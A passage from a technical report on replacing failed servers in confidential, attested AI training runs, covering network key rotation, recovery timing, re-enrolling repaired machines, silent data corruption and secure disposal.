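Messaging Layer Security, a protocol that RFC 9420 defines for encrypted group chats, needs far fewer encryptions. It arranges the members as the leaves of a binary tree, which has 11 levels above the leaves for 2,048 machines. Each branching point has its own key pair, and a machine holds the private keys only for the points on its path to the top. To remove a machine, another member creates new secrets along its own path and encrypts each one for the branch next to that path. A single encryption can serve as many as 1,024 machines. The removed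 machine still holds the keys for the branches that contain it, so the sender has to encrypt separately for the smaller branches around it. In a complete tree, the removal takes between 10 and 20 encryptions, plus a separate message to bring in the spare.

The saving shrinks if the tree has gaps, meaning branching points without keys. Each removal leaves some gaps, which last until a machine below them sends an update. If one central service makes every change, the gaps build up and the number of encryptions rises back towards one per machine.

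For 2,048 machines, separate messages are better. The tree would save perhaps 0.2 seconds, but with either method the run has to wait for the slowest machine to install the key and confirm it. Messaging Layer Security also avoids relying on a trusted central service for group keys, but that benefit has little value in a run that already depends on a membership service. Even a job with 131,072 GPUs in 16,384 servers would need only about 3.3 megabytes of separate messages.

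### Changing the key on an Ultra Ethernet network

*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes the optional group-key encryption in Ultra Ethernet, an open network standard for AI and scientific computing. Network endpoints, roughly equivalent to network cards, form a "secure domain" whose members all share one key. A management service distributes the key and controls membership.

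In its specification, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) gives two ways to remove an endpoint. The manager can change the domain's key, or it can create a new domain without that endpoint and move the others across. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list no change to the removal procedure and only a small clarification that affects key changes. A key change works like this:

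1. The manager tells every endpoint to move to a new key.
2. Each endpoint stores the new key beside the old one and accepts packets encrypted with either.
3. Each endpoint starts sending with the new key.
4. After a transition period, the endpoints disable the old key and drop any packets that still use it.

The overlap avoids a pause because receivers still accept packets already in transit. It also lets the removed machine read new traffic until the last sender changes keys, and forge messages until the last receiver disables the old key. For example, if the slowest sender changes after two seconds and the manager ends the transition after five, the removed machine can read some traffic for two seconds and send false gradients for five. A single 400-gigabit port can send up to 100 gigabytes in two seconds. Anyone with the old key can also still read traffic recorded before the change.

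The consortium requires only that the transition be shorter than the key's lifetime, which it puts at between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on the security assumptions. With 4,096-byte packets on a 400-gigabit port running at full speed, that is between 11 seconds and 33 minutes. The longer limit is more than twice the 828 seconds projected between failures in a job with 131,072 GPUs, so another machine could fail during a transition. Each endpoint has room for only two keys per domain, so the manager would have to end one transition before starting the next. If several machines fail together, it should remove them all with one key change.

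A long overlap suits routine key changes but not removals. In an ordinary synchronous run, the failure has already stopped training, so the members can install the new key and disable the old one before they send anything secret. This should add little or no delay, because they can do it during the other restart stages. An overlap is more useful in a system like Meta's, where the unaffected groups keep training. There the manager should wait until every endpoint has confirmed receiving the new key before ordering them all to switch. That limits the exposure to the time the order takes to reach the slowest endpoint, plus a brief allowance for packets still in transit.

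Some of the standard's other key updates don't exclude anyone. In one mode, the endpoints calculate each sender's key from the group key, the sender's identity, a packet counter and a period number called an epoch. A new epoch changes the calculated keys, and Hoefler and colleagues write that the manager uses epochs to help add and remove members. But a removed machine that still has the group key can calculate the new keys too, because the packets carry the epoch and the counter. To exclude that machine, the manager must issue a new random group key that isn't derived from the old one.

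The spare gives the operator another reason to change the key. The cipher needs a different number for every packet encrypted with the same key, and the standard builds this number from the sender's identity and a counter. If the spare took over the old machine's network identity and started its counter at zero, it would repeat numbers the old machine had already used. An eavesdropper could then compare the two sets of packets to learn about their contents, and might be able to forge others. The consortium requires a new epoch or a new key when an endpoint rejoins without its old counter, and the same rule should apply to a spare that inherits an identity.

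To protect the cipher, an endpoint must drop *all* traffic in the domain once too many packets have failed authentication. Even after a key change, a removed machine that is still connected could try to trigger this by sending a flood of forged packets carrying the new key's label. The operator should therefore block the machine's ports within seconds.

The consortium leaves attestation, key generation and key distribution to whoever builds the system. A product could therefore meet the standard without linking its key manager to the run's membership list, and the operator would have to build that link. The group key is in the protected part of the network card, so shutting down the confidential virtual machine may not erase it.

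### Encryption between servers today

Existing confidential GPU servers may not be able to use this kind of hardware encryption at full speed. Asad and Grunseid report that network cards cannot read GPU memory directly in confidential mode, so data for another server has to pass through the CPU. Hoefler and colleagues expect Ultra Ethernet's encryption to work alongside TDISP, a standard for connecting devices securely to confidential virtual machines. Asad and Grunseid's test system did not yet support TDISP.

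This detour makes pairwise encryption in software more practical. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second between each GPU and the processor, and found that one processor core could encrypt up to 13.9 gigabytes per second, so one extra core per GPU in each direction might be enough. The keys would stay in the virtual machine's protected memory, and removing a machine would affect only its neighbours. Pairwise encryption in software looks like the better choice for an attested run on current hardware, although nobody appears to have published a test at scale.

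MACsec, an older Ethernet encryption standard, protects each link separately, such as the one between a server and its switch. When a server leaves, the operator shuts down its link. The other links need new keys only if they share a long-term key with it. Seaman's note on improving MACsec's key protocol distinguishes the key that encrypts data from the long-term key, which an attacker might obtain by stealing equipment. Devices use the long-term key to protect new data keys in transit, so the operator has to replace any long-term key the removed server held. Ordinary MACsec also leaves data unencrypted inside each switch, so it can't protect the run from a hostile switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining MACsec with IPsec and Ultra Ethernet's encryption because none is sufficient alone.

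### NVLink inside a server or rack

NVIDIA does not appear to have published how its GPUs agree on NVLink encryption keys, or whether they can change them while a job is running. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who had found no public documentation was told that support on the B200 would arrive in a later release. NVIDIA now lists the feature for the B200 and B300, but the listing doesn't show whether keys can be changed during a job. NVIDIA stated in the release notes for an earlier driver that Blackwell did not support key rotation when a confidential virtual machine used a single GPU, though that limit may not apply to NVLink.

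This hardly matters if the operator replaces a whole eight-GPU server, because the NVLink keys leave with it and the new server sets up its own. Hopper, the previous generation, has no NVLink keys to change in its eight-GPU mode, because NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance.

The gap is more serious in a 72-GPU rack. If staff replace one tray of four GPUs, the other 68 may still use keys that the removed tray also holds. Nertney and Gilson presented NVIDIA's multi-node design for confidential computing on these racks, but no public NVIDIA document appears to explain how to change the keys after a tray swap. Until one does, the safest course is to stop the job on that rack, reset all 72 GPUs and attest the whole rack again before it receives any secrets.

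## The swap, step by step and second by second

Suppose a stage 3 server loses power in the earlier job with 128 servers, which trains 16 copies of the model in eight stages. A hot spare is waiting. It has booted, passed its enrolment checks and warmed up on public text, but it has no keys to the weights. The other servers soon stop, because they can't finish exchanging data without the missing one. The run then has to complete these steps:

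| Step | Has to wait for | Can overlap with | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the failure | Nothing | Step 3 | None |
| 2. Sign the replacement order and issue a new membership list | Step 1 | Step 3 | Other members confirm that the server has stopped responding |
| 3. Attest the spare | A nonce from the key broker | Steps 1 and 2 | The verifier judges new evidence |
| 4. Release the keys | Steps 2 and 3 | Members installing their own new keys | The broker checks the order, the result and the certificate |
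| 5. Connect the spare to its neighbours | Step 4 | Step 6 | Both ends prove their identity |
| 6. Copy the failed server's state to the spare | Step 4 | Step 5 | Both ends prove their identity, and the spare checks the data |
| 7. Return to the same training step and resume | Everything above | Nothing | Every member has confirmed the new list and keys |

Attestation delays the run only if it finishes after the membership service has signed the replacement order, so the broker can save time by challenging the spare as soon as a member looks doubtful. If the alarm is false, the spare has done one unnecessary check and received no keys.

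### Noticing the failure

Detecting a failure can take longer than the whole swap. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, waits ten minutes by default before it times out when a process stops responding. The paper's own system, in which training processes report to a controller every second, detected a failure in 6 seconds on 128 GPUs.

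That works for a server that goes silent, but a stuck server is harder to detect, especially in reinforcement learning, where machines may sit idle while they wait for a tool to return a result. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that waits for five minutes without GPU activity before it treats a training machine as failed. For machines that generate answers, it waits 60 seconds and then checks whether the machine responds. A few seconds of attestation would add little to a five-minute wait.

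### How the fastest systems shorten the swap

TrainMover, the system built by Lao and colleagues, does as much as possible before the failure. The standby warms up in isolation, as described earlier, so the other machines don't have to help it. The system also splits the work of connecting the GPUs into two phases. On 64 A100 GPUs, setting up all the connections from scratch took about 50 seconds:

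| Part of the setup | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Contact the other machines | 2.5 |
| Work out the network layout | 9.4 |
| Connect the GPUs inside each server | 21.5 |
| Connect the servers to each other | 17.1 |

Only the last part depends on having the new machine in place. TrainMover does the rest in the background while training continues. At the swap, it replaces only the connections that led to the old machine. In a test with a very large model, this cut the time training waited for connections from 51 seconds to 7.

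The standby must also be able to replace any machine. Lao and colleagues rely on machines in a large run doing nearly identical work. After warming up as a first, middle and last stage, the standby keeps the middle-stage setup, because most machines have that role. If it has to replace a first-stage or last-stage machine, it only needs to allocate memory for a few extra layers. One spare can therefore cover the whole job, and it doesn't need an assigned role, or the keys for that role, until the swap.

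At 1,024 GPUs, TrainMover paused training for less than 20 seconds in planned replacements and less than 30 seconds after unexpected failures. The 30-second figure is the right one for planning a response to failures. At one failure every 828 seconds, using it instead of the 20-second figure raises the estimated time lost from 2.4% of the run to 3.6%. Both estimates assume that the system knows immediately which machine has failed. Lao and colleagues don't name the GPU model in the 1,024-GPU test.

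*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on preserving the failed machine's state. In each training step, every GPU copies its state to its own server's memory. It also sends a partner on another server its share of the optimizer state, the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. The weights don't need an extra copy, because other copies of the model already have them. On 256 GPUs, a step took 3.12 seconds with this copying and 3.13 without it, so the copying caused no visible slowdown.

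After a failure, PHOENIX pauses the surviving machines, adds a spare, rebuilds the communication groups and restores the missing state. The run has to repeat at most one training step. Recovery took 17.1 seconds on 32 A100 GPUs and 29.8 seconds on 512, compared with an average of 150 seconds for an ordinary restart from a checkpoint. Rebuilding the groups took most of the time.

Kim and colleagues measured an 88-second recovery with a prepared spare on 64 A100 GPUs, as a baseline for their system, Leto. Without a prepared spare, recovery took 127 seconds. Of the 88 seconds, 53 went on repeating work and 35 on loading the checkpoint and finishing the setup, because the spare couldn't complete some of its connections until it was assigned a role. This baseline saved a checkpoint only every 11 steps, so saving one at every step, as PHOENIX does, should remove most of the 53 seconds.

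FFTrainer cut software setup on a replacement machine from 813 seconds to 7 by downloading a complete image to every server beforehand. In the baseline that Zhao and colleagues measured, starting the software environment took 392 seconds and installing the programs it needed took another 421. With the image already in place, starting the environment took 7 seconds and nothing had to be installed. An attested run has to prepare a complete image in advance anyway, because the verifier can only approve an image whose contents the operator has already fixed.

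FFTrainer also lets a machine load its part of the model while it connects to the others. In ordinary training software, a machine has to join the network before it can find out which part to load. FFTrainer gives it that information separately. Loading and connecting took 16 seconds in total.

| System | Test hardware | Recovery time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainMover | 1,024 GPUs | Under 30 s | The swap only, without detection or repeated work |
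| PHOENIX | 512 A100s | 29.8 s | The swap, with at most one step to repeat |
| Leto's baseline with a prepared spare | 64 A100s | 88 s | Setup, loading and 53 s of repeated work |
| FFTrainer | 128 RTX 4090s | 29 s | Detection, starting the software, connecting and loading |

None of these tests is reported to include attestation. The A100 and RTX 4090 lack the confidential mode that NVIDIA introduced with the H100, so most of the results come from hardware that an attested run couldn't use.

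It is also unclear how the times would grow in a much larger run. Lao and colleagues found that the time rose by no more than 10 seconds between 32 and 1,024 GPUs, and they argue that it should stay nearly constant because only the failed machine's neighbours have to reconnect. PHOENIX instead rebuilds whole groups. Its recovery would take about 55 seconds at 131,072 GPUs if each doubling of the GPU count adds the same number of seconds, but nearly an hour if each added GPU adds the same amount of time. Its published results fit the first pattern better, but they stop at 512 GPUs, which is too few to be confident about 131,072.

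### Moving the state to the spare

The spare can get the failed server's state from storage or from the memory of other members. Storage is often slow because many machines read from it at once. Lao and colleagues calculate that Meta's storage for Llama 3 could supply only 0.27 to 0.93 gigabytes per second to each server. In their tests with a 39-billion-parameter model, loading a checkpoint at 0.25 gigabytes per second per GPU took 750 seconds. When they instead copied the state directly from the departing machine, the whole interruption lasted 6 to 9 seconds.

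After a sudden failure, the failed machine can't send its state, so a copy must already exist somewhere else. Many large runs divide the optimizer state among the copies of the model to save memory, so each part exists only once. TrainMover then has to read the state from storage unless another system keeps copies in memory. Combining TrainMover's connections with PHOENIX's copies looks like the best option, although nobody seems to have tested the two together.

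Confidential mode would slow the transfer. Lao and colleagues assume that network cards can read GPU memory directly, at hundreds of gigabytes per second. In the confidential system described earlier, data must pass through the processor, at about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. If each GPU needs 80 gigabytes of state, the transfer takes at least 8 seconds, even when all eight GPUs load at the same time. PHOENIX's copying would also slow down, taking 8 seconds of every step to copy 80 gigabytes. That fits within the 20-second steps Meta reports but could delay other traffic on the same route.

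Both ends of a transfer have to authenticate. A member that sends state to an impostor gives away the weights, and a spare that accepts state from an impostor may bring false numbers into the run. The membership list contains each machine's public key, so the spare and the sender can each sign a new challenge and then agree on a temporary encryption key. The signed messages should include the membership list's number, the stage and the training step. Otherwise an attacker might be able to replay a transfer from an earlier swap.

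Storage needs a different check because the people who run it may be hostile. Authenticated encryption can reveal whether anyone has altered a checkpoint, but the storage system could still supply a genuine but outdated one. The spare would then train with old weights while the other machines used current ones, perhaps without an obvious error. To prevent this, the replacement order should include a hash of the exact checkpoint. The store should also require the spare's certificate, although encryption protects the weights even if the store skips this check.

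With copies in memory, the spare can check the weights it receives against a second source. In the 128-server job, 15 other servers hold the same stage 3 weights, so the spare can receive the weights from one and request a hash of them from another. The failed server's share of the optimizer state is harder to verify, because only its partner has a copy. Each server could sign a hash of its share whenever it sent a copy to its partner, so that the spare would detect any change the partner made. This would add work to every step, and none of these four systems appears to do it.

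Xie and colleagues choose the partner from the machines that hold the same part of the model. This also suits an attested run, because no server gains access to another stage through the copy. PHOENIX records which machine has which part in a separate coordination service. In an attested run, only the membership service would need to be able to change that record, because anyone else who could edit it might send a part of the model to the wrong machine.

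### How long a cold machine takes to boot

If no spare is running, the operator has to start a confidential virtual machine first. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) measured boot times for virtual machines with eight virtual processors and no GPUs. With 256 gigabytes of memory, AMD's confidential virtual machines took 31 seconds to boot and Intel's took 24. Ordinary virtual machines on the same servers took 5 and 4 seconds, respectively.

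Boot time rose with memory, mainly because the host software sets aside all the memory before launch. An eight-GPU training server often has about 2 terabytes. If boot time keeps rising at the rate seen between 128 and 256 gigabytes, such a server would take about three minutes to boot on AMD and 100 seconds on Intel. Boot time also depends heavily on software versions. With an older Linux kernel, the AMD machine took only 10 seconds at 256 gigabytes.

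A confidential virtual machine is also slow the first time it uses each part of its memory, because it has to accept that memory from the host. Misono and colleagues found that filling 32 gigabytes took 10 to 14 seconds longer than on an ordinary virtual machine the first time, but almost no longer the second time. A spare should therefore fill the memory it will need for checkpoints while it waits.

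GPUs can add much more time. Augustin (2024), in *Slow PCI initialization during VM boot*, reported that an ordinary virtual machine with four H100 GPUs took about two minutes to boot and set them up. The kernel has to find out how much address space each GPU needs. In a later message, Augustin quotes another developer, who explained that the kernel repeatedly turned access to the device off and on while doing this. A fix described in Launchpad's *VM boots slowly with large-BAR GPU Passthrough due to pci/probe.c redundancy* halved the delay, and a change to the virtual machine's settings reduced it much further.

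Red Hat's *Long Boot Times for VMs with GPUs in OpenShift Container Platform 4.19* reports the longest delays, at 10 to 30 minutes, and slow reboots as well. This support notice covers one version of Red Hat's platform and doesn't mention confidential mode, so its figures show how slow GPU setup can be when something goes wrong, not how long a normal boot takes. The 20-minute setup in the CENSUS test used a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, but on a rented cloud machine, and an operator with its own servers might do much better.

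Some preparation can happen well before the boot. In the rental network of Patidar and colleagues, the platform prepares the encrypted image, its expected measurements, and a script that puts the GPUs into a protected mode before launch. None of this depends on which member will fail, so a training operator could finish it for every reserve server at the start of the run.

### Three estimated timelines

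These timelines are estimates for an eight-GPU server joining a run of about 1,024 GPUs. They combine results from separate systems, because nobody appears to have published a measurement of the whole sequence. They use these assumptions:

- The run detects the failure after 6 seconds, as in FFTrainer.
- If the spare has already booted, the broker challenges it after two seconds of silence. The check takes 8.3 seconds, the slower of the two measurements discussed earlier, and releasing the keys takes another second.
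- Connecting the spare and loading its state takes 38 seconds. This is TrainMover's upper limit of 30 seconds plus 8 seconds for slower transfers in confidential mode.
- Warming up takes 108 seconds, the average in the restart breakdown for 8,192 GPUs.
- A normal training step takes 20 seconds.

| Stage | Hot spare with a fresh challenge | Booted but unattested spare | Cold machine |
|---|---|---|---|
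| Detect the failure | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Boot | None | None | 240 s, or 600 to 1,800 s |
| Finish the check and release keys | 5 s | 5 s | 9 s |
| Warm up | None | 108 s | 108 s |
| Connect and load the state | 38 s | 38 s | 38 s |
| **Training resumes after** | **49 s** | **157 s** | **401 s, or 761 to 1,961 s** |
| **First step finishes after** | **69 s** | **177 s** | **421 s, or 781 to 1,981 s** |

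The unattested spare has booted the approved image, and staff have inspected it and recorded its devices. Its security check takes no longer than the hot spare's, but the swap takes 108 seconds longer because the machine still has to warm up. According to Asad and Grunseid, a GPU in confidential mode releases the keys for its encrypted session only after attestation succeeds, so the spare can't run the training code on its GPUs before then. Attesting a spare early lets it warm up in advance, which saves far more time than the few seconds cut from checking. The spare can do the background part of the connection setup, which would take about 44 seconds, while it warms up.

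Staff have also already inspected and listed the cold machine. Its faster boot time of 240 seconds is made up of 100 seconds for memory on an Intel server, two minutes for eight GPUs with the kernel fix, and a small margin. The slower range is based on Red Hat's delays. A machine that nobody has inspected would take far longer than either.

At the Llama 3 failure rate, the run would lose about 0.4% of its time with the hot spare, 1.4% with the unattested spare and 3.6% with the cold machine, or 7 to 18% if the cold machine boots slowly. These figures exclude repeated work. At one failure every 828 seconds, the run would lose 6% of its time even with the hot spare, and a slow-booting cold machine might still be starting when the next member failed.

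The attestation time is the least certain number in the hot spare's timeline. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Niroula, Shan and Ding, 2026) cites a typical figure of under 10 milliseconds, but that comes from tests of virtual machines without GPUs and is far below either published measurement of the full exchange with a GPU. The earlier upper estimate of 66 seconds for eight GPUs would raise the hot spare's total from 49 seconds to 107.

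### Which checks have to happen during the swap

Some checks can't be done until a member fails. The membership service has to confirm the failure, the broker has to approve the spare for whichever role is vacant, and the members have to agree on the new list and replace the old network keys. The spare and its neighbours also have to authenticate each other when they connect, and the spare has to check the state it receives. Most of these steps are short exchanges of signed messages. The slowest may be waiting for every member to confirm the new list and keys.

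The operator could, however, skip the fresh challenge and rely on the spare's last scheduled check. This would save only about 4 of the 49 seconds, because most of the challenge overlaps with detection, so the earlier argument for requiring it still holds.

Everything else can happen beforehand, including all the enrolment steps, the warm-up and copying the manufacturers' certificates and lists to a local verifier.

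An operator could cut some of the remaining delay by sending encrypted state to the spare during the attestation check and releasing the key only if the spare passes. A spare that failed would have only ciphertext. But a thief could save that ciphertext and try to steal the key later, so each transfer would need a new key that the broker deleted afterwards.

The largest runs, with one failure every 828 seconds, would need to swap in the hot spare within 25 seconds to reach an ETTR of 0.97. Connecting the spare and loading its state already take 38 seconds, so they would miss that limit even with no challenge. Letting the unaffected groups continue, as in Meta's system, would help much more than removing security checks, because only the failed server's group would have to wait for the spare and its attestation.

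## Readmitting restarted, evicted and repaired machines

Many failures don't require replacing a machine. ByteDance, for example, fixed 22.7% of its failures by restarting on the same machines. Other machines leave the run and return later, either because they were healthy all along or because they have been repaired. What happened to a machine in the meantime determines how much of its earlier proof still holds.

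### Restarting on the same machine

Kim and colleagues call a failure "hardware-operable" if training can resume on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. For example, an uncorrectable error in a GPU's memory can kill the training process but leave the rest of the memory usable.

Their system, Leto, avoids reloading the weights after such a failure. On each server, a state manager process owns the GPU memory that contains the weights and optimizer state, so they survive when the training process dies. A standby process, already set up for the same GPUs and role, then takes over by attaching to that memory. Leto also keeps redundant data in the server's main memory, which it can use to rebuild damaged parts. On clusters of up to 72 A100 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpoint-based systems. With that speedup, the 88-second recovery described earlier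 would take roughly 14 to 24 seconds.

The existing attestation can cover this kind of restart. The evidence shows how the virtual machine booted and which GPUs it uses, and neither changes when one process replaces another. The virtual machine also still has its private key. The attestation stops being enough when the code changes or something beneath the process restarts:

| What restarts | Does the existing attestation still cover it? |
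|---|---|
| The training process, with the same program | Yes |
| The training process, with new code | Only if the operator has approved the new program |
| The GPU driver | No, because the encrypted session with the GPU may be lost |
| A GPU | No, because it needs a new session |
| The virtual machine | No, because it has lost its private key |

An engineer can restart the driver by accident. NVIDIA recommends a persistence mode that stops the driver from exiting when no program is using the GPU. Google Cloud warns that restarting the service that provides this mode can break the secure connection and force a reboot.

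ByteDance holds back non-urgent code changes until the next failure and applies them during the recovery, so a restart that looks routine may start a different program. Software on the machine should therefore check the program against the approved list before the program runs. Reverting to earlier code fixed another 9.2% of ByteDance's failures, so the list should include the previous version unless it has a security flaw.

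Leto would need some changes for an attested run. The state manager should let only the approved training program attach to the weights, and the redundant data should stay in the virtual machine's protected memory. Kim and colleagues tested Leto on A100s, which lack confidential mode, so it's unclear whether the handover would work in that mode.

The operator can still send a fresh attestation challenge after a restart. The machine already has its secrets, so training doesn't need to wait for the answer.

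### Returning healthy machines to the pool

When a job hangs, ByteDance's system compares what each training process was doing, finds those that differ from the majority, and removes the group of machines they share. In one case described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, it removed six machines. Several days of stress tests found defective GPU cores in two of them, so the other four were probably healthy. If each group had eight machines and testing took three days, the earlier rate of 15 group removals in three months would keep an average of four machines out for testing.

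A healthy machine should come back as a spare, with new attestation evidence, because another machine has taken its role and the operator has revoked its old certificate. The tests may also have changed the machine. ByteDance traced a slowdown in one job to NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, which had removed a lock on the GPUs' clock frequency and left them running slower than intended. None of the attestation fields in the earlier policy covers clock speed, so a GPU in this state could pass every security check and then slow the whole run.

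Rebooting may not undo such changes. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* explains that the GPU's confidential-mode setting persists across reboots, so if a technician turns it off for a test, somebody has to turn it on again.

The operator should shut down the virtual machine before testing starts, so that the diagnostic software never runs while the machine holds the training run's keys. Afterwards, staff restore the saved settings, boot the approved image and repeat the attestation checks made at first enrolment. If nobody has opened the case, staff can skip the physical inspection and keep the existing device records.

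A returning machine also needs a speed test. *GUARD*, which describes a system for finding slow machines in training clusters, notes that standard stress and communication tests mainly check whether a machine works correctly and often miss one that has become slow. Timing the same short training job on every returning machine should expose most slow machines.

### Why attestation can't clear a machine suspected of silent data corruption

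A GPU with approved firmware can still compute wrong results. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance that had done so silently. The GPUs' status registers, memory error counts, clock speeds and temperatures looked no different from those of healthy GPUs, and attestation would presumably pass all 23.

Diagnostic tools miss many of these faults too. In 2025, ByteDance reported that NVIDIA's tool caught 70% of defective GPUs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure and adds that a test typically takes several hours per GPU. But Zheng and colleagues found that hardware tools caught only 30% of the defective GPUs in their evaluation. The two figures may differ because newer methods have found faults that the tools miss, so more GPUs are now known to be defective.

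Suppose one machine in an evicted group of eight has a defective GPU. With 70% recall, there is a 30% chance that all eight machines pass and the operator returns the defective one to the pool. With 30% recall, the chance is 70%.

Repeating a test helps only with the more frequent faults. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. If each run has a 2% chance of exposing the fault, about 150 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it. The rarest faults that Zheng and colleagues confirmed appeared about once in 100 million replays, so passing a test of any fixed length isn't enough to clear a suspect machine.

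The best available test repeats the work that went wrong. Zheng and colleagues built a system that replays the same model, checkpoint and data on suspect and healthy machines and looks for the first difference between their results. This requires training software that gives identical results every time on healthy hardware. The system has identified 40 defective GPUs. Training resumes on other machines within an hour, and confirming the faulty GPU takes less than another hour.

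This test is awkward in an attested run because the suspect machine needs real weights and training data. Giving it that data seems acceptable if only its arithmetic is suspect. The machine can attest again and receive the keys for one saved replay, which it runs on a network separate from the training run so that its wrong answers can't affect the model. Zheng and colleagues also narrow each fault to the smallest calculation that reproduces it, so later tests may need much less secret data.

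Once a test confirms the fault, the operator should replace the GPU. Every fault that Lei and colleagues detected was permanent and recurred on the same device, and Zheng and colleagues found that the error rate usually rises over time.

The decision is harder when the replay finds nothing. If other machines are available, the suspect machine should do less important work. If the run needs it back, the operator should check its results during training. Lei and colleagues' system checks selected calculations as they happen and repeats suspicious ones when the GPU is idle. It slowed jobs of around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86% and found 13 faulty GPUs. Such monitoring is useful for every machine in the run, since 40% of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' study appeared about a year after deployment.

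### Which identities change after a repair

A machine's name says little about its hardware. When an operator deletes a faulty machine from one of Google Cloud's managed training clusters, the service may create a new one with the same name. A machine that the operator reports as faulty may also return on a different physical host. The inventory for an attested run should therefore list the identity of each important part:

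| Part replaced | What changes | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processor | Its registration ID and key, and possibly the whole server's platform keys | Register the change with Intel and record the new identities |
| AMD processor | The secret from which it derives its attestation key | Obtain and record the new chip's certificate |
| GPU | Its fused identity key and certificate | Record the certificate, update the firmware and turn on confidential mode |
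| Network card | Its device identity and network address | Record both and update the network's access list |
| Security chip | Its identity key | Record the new key and replace any secrets that only the old chip could unlock |

Intel's system is the most complicated because the processors in a server share a set of platform keys. Intel also gives each processor its own registration ID and key pair. The server sends the platform keys to Intel in an encrypted file called a platform manifest, which every processor signs. Intel's registration service checks the signatures and issues the certificates the server needs for attestation.

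Intel has a separate procedure for adding a processor to a registered server. Staff can instead reset the server's security settings, which creates new platform keys and requires a new registration. The admission policy can allow both, but staff should check every recorded identity afterwards.

A repaired server can boot normally and still be unable to attest. Fortanix, a security software company, notes that automatic registration with Intel is off by default. Staff have to turn it on or register the server by hand.

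GPUs don't need this registration, because they come with signed identity certificates. But a replacement that has sat on a shelf may have old firmware. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list minimum versions, such as 1.8.0 for an H100 or H200 in single-GPU confidential mode.

The repair may also involve a new driver. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU's evidence covers the firmware that the driver loads but not the driver itself, so the operator has to check the driver through the virtual machine's own measurements.

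### Re-enrolling a repaired machine

A repair gives somebody a reason to open the case, so the machine needs most of the checks that a new one would:

1. The operator suspends the machine's inventory entry before the repair.
2. Staff inspect the new part and compare its identity with the supplier's records.
3. A technician fits the part and records the old and new identities on the repair order.
4. Staff inspect the rest of the machine, register any processor change, and restore the approved firmware and settings.
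5. The machine boots the approved image and produces new evidence.
6. The verifier compares every device with the old inventory entry. Only identities that the repair should have changed may differ.
7. Two people approve the new entry and put the old part on the operator's revocation list.
8. The machine passes its health test, receives a new credential and joins the pool as a spare.

The comparison in step 6 would show if a technician had replaced a second GPU without permission. It wouldn't reveal a circuit board hidden between the processor and its memory, so step 4 includes the whole machine.

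The technician who fitted the part shouldn't be one of the two approvers. Thiergart and colleagues include US government advice to consider rotating these duties, which makes collusion harder. They also suggest enforcing the two-approver rule cryptographically, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Their draft requires a cleared employee to escort any visiting supplier technician and log what the technician does. Waiting an hour for a second approval doesn't delay training as long as the pool has other spares.

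### Erasing secrets and returning parts

Switching off a machine clears the weights and keys from its processor and GPU memory, but not from its drives. ByteDance's system saves checkpoints to local drives and sends backup copies to machines in other parallel groups. A removed machine may therefore contain parts of the model that it never trained.

Overwriting a solid-state drive doesn't reliably erase it, because the drive may have set aside worn areas that ordinary software can't reach. It's better to encrypt everything on the drive from the start, with a key unique to that machine. The operator can then make the data unreadable by deleting every copy of the key, including the key broker's. This doesn't work if the drive uses a checkpoint key that other machines still need.

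A dead machine can't run an erasure program, but deleting the drive's encryption key still makes the encrypted data unreadable. Ordinary memory loses its contents without power, though this can take minutes if the memory is very cold. Staff should therefore disconnect the machine from power and wait before removing parts. If they can't be sure that everything on a drive was encrypted, they should destroy the drive.

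Nobody can erase the identity keys built into the processor and GPUs. A discarded GPU that still works could sign genuine evidence for its next owner, so the operator should revoke the GPU's identity before it leaves the building.

The manufacturer may want a faulty GPU back for a warranty claim or to study the fault. The operator should send it without any drives or the saved replay, which contains weights and training data. Lei and colleagues found that one GPU gave wrong results only for input numbers in certain ranges. For a fault like that, the operator could supply random numbers in the same range instead, after checking that they trigger the error.

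A replacement from the manufacturer should go through the same checks as any new part. If the manufacturer returns the same processor, the operator should use it outside the attested run. Somebody could have extracted its attestation key while it was away, as in the TEE.fail attack. Putting the processor back on the list of approved processors would make the stolen key useful again.

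## Handling shortages and failed checks without bypassing the policy

An operator that holds suspect machines back until they pass every check will sometimes have no spare ready when a machine in the run fails. A verifier outage or a firmware security notice can also make every spare in a full pool unusable. Thousands of GPUs then sit idle, even though the spares look healthy and relaxing one rule would restart training in about a minute.

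### How people weaken a policy under pressure

| Shortcut | Sign in the logs | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an expired result | The broker released a key after the result's expiry time, or the result contains a nonce from an earlier check | Challenge the spare again, which takes seconds |
| Widening the reference values | Someone approved a new value soon after a refusal, or approved a range of versions | Approve the exact measurement of one tested build |
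| Admitting a machine in debug or non-confidential mode | The debug field isn't "disabled", or a GPU is ready for work but the verifier has no record of it | Correct the setting, reset the GPUs, reboot and attest again |
| Skipping checks while the verifier is down | A key release has no matching verifier decision, or a test verifier signed the decision | Use a second verifier, or run with fewer machines |
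| Leaving an emergency exception in force | An admission cites an exception after the emergency ended | Grant exceptions that end automatically |

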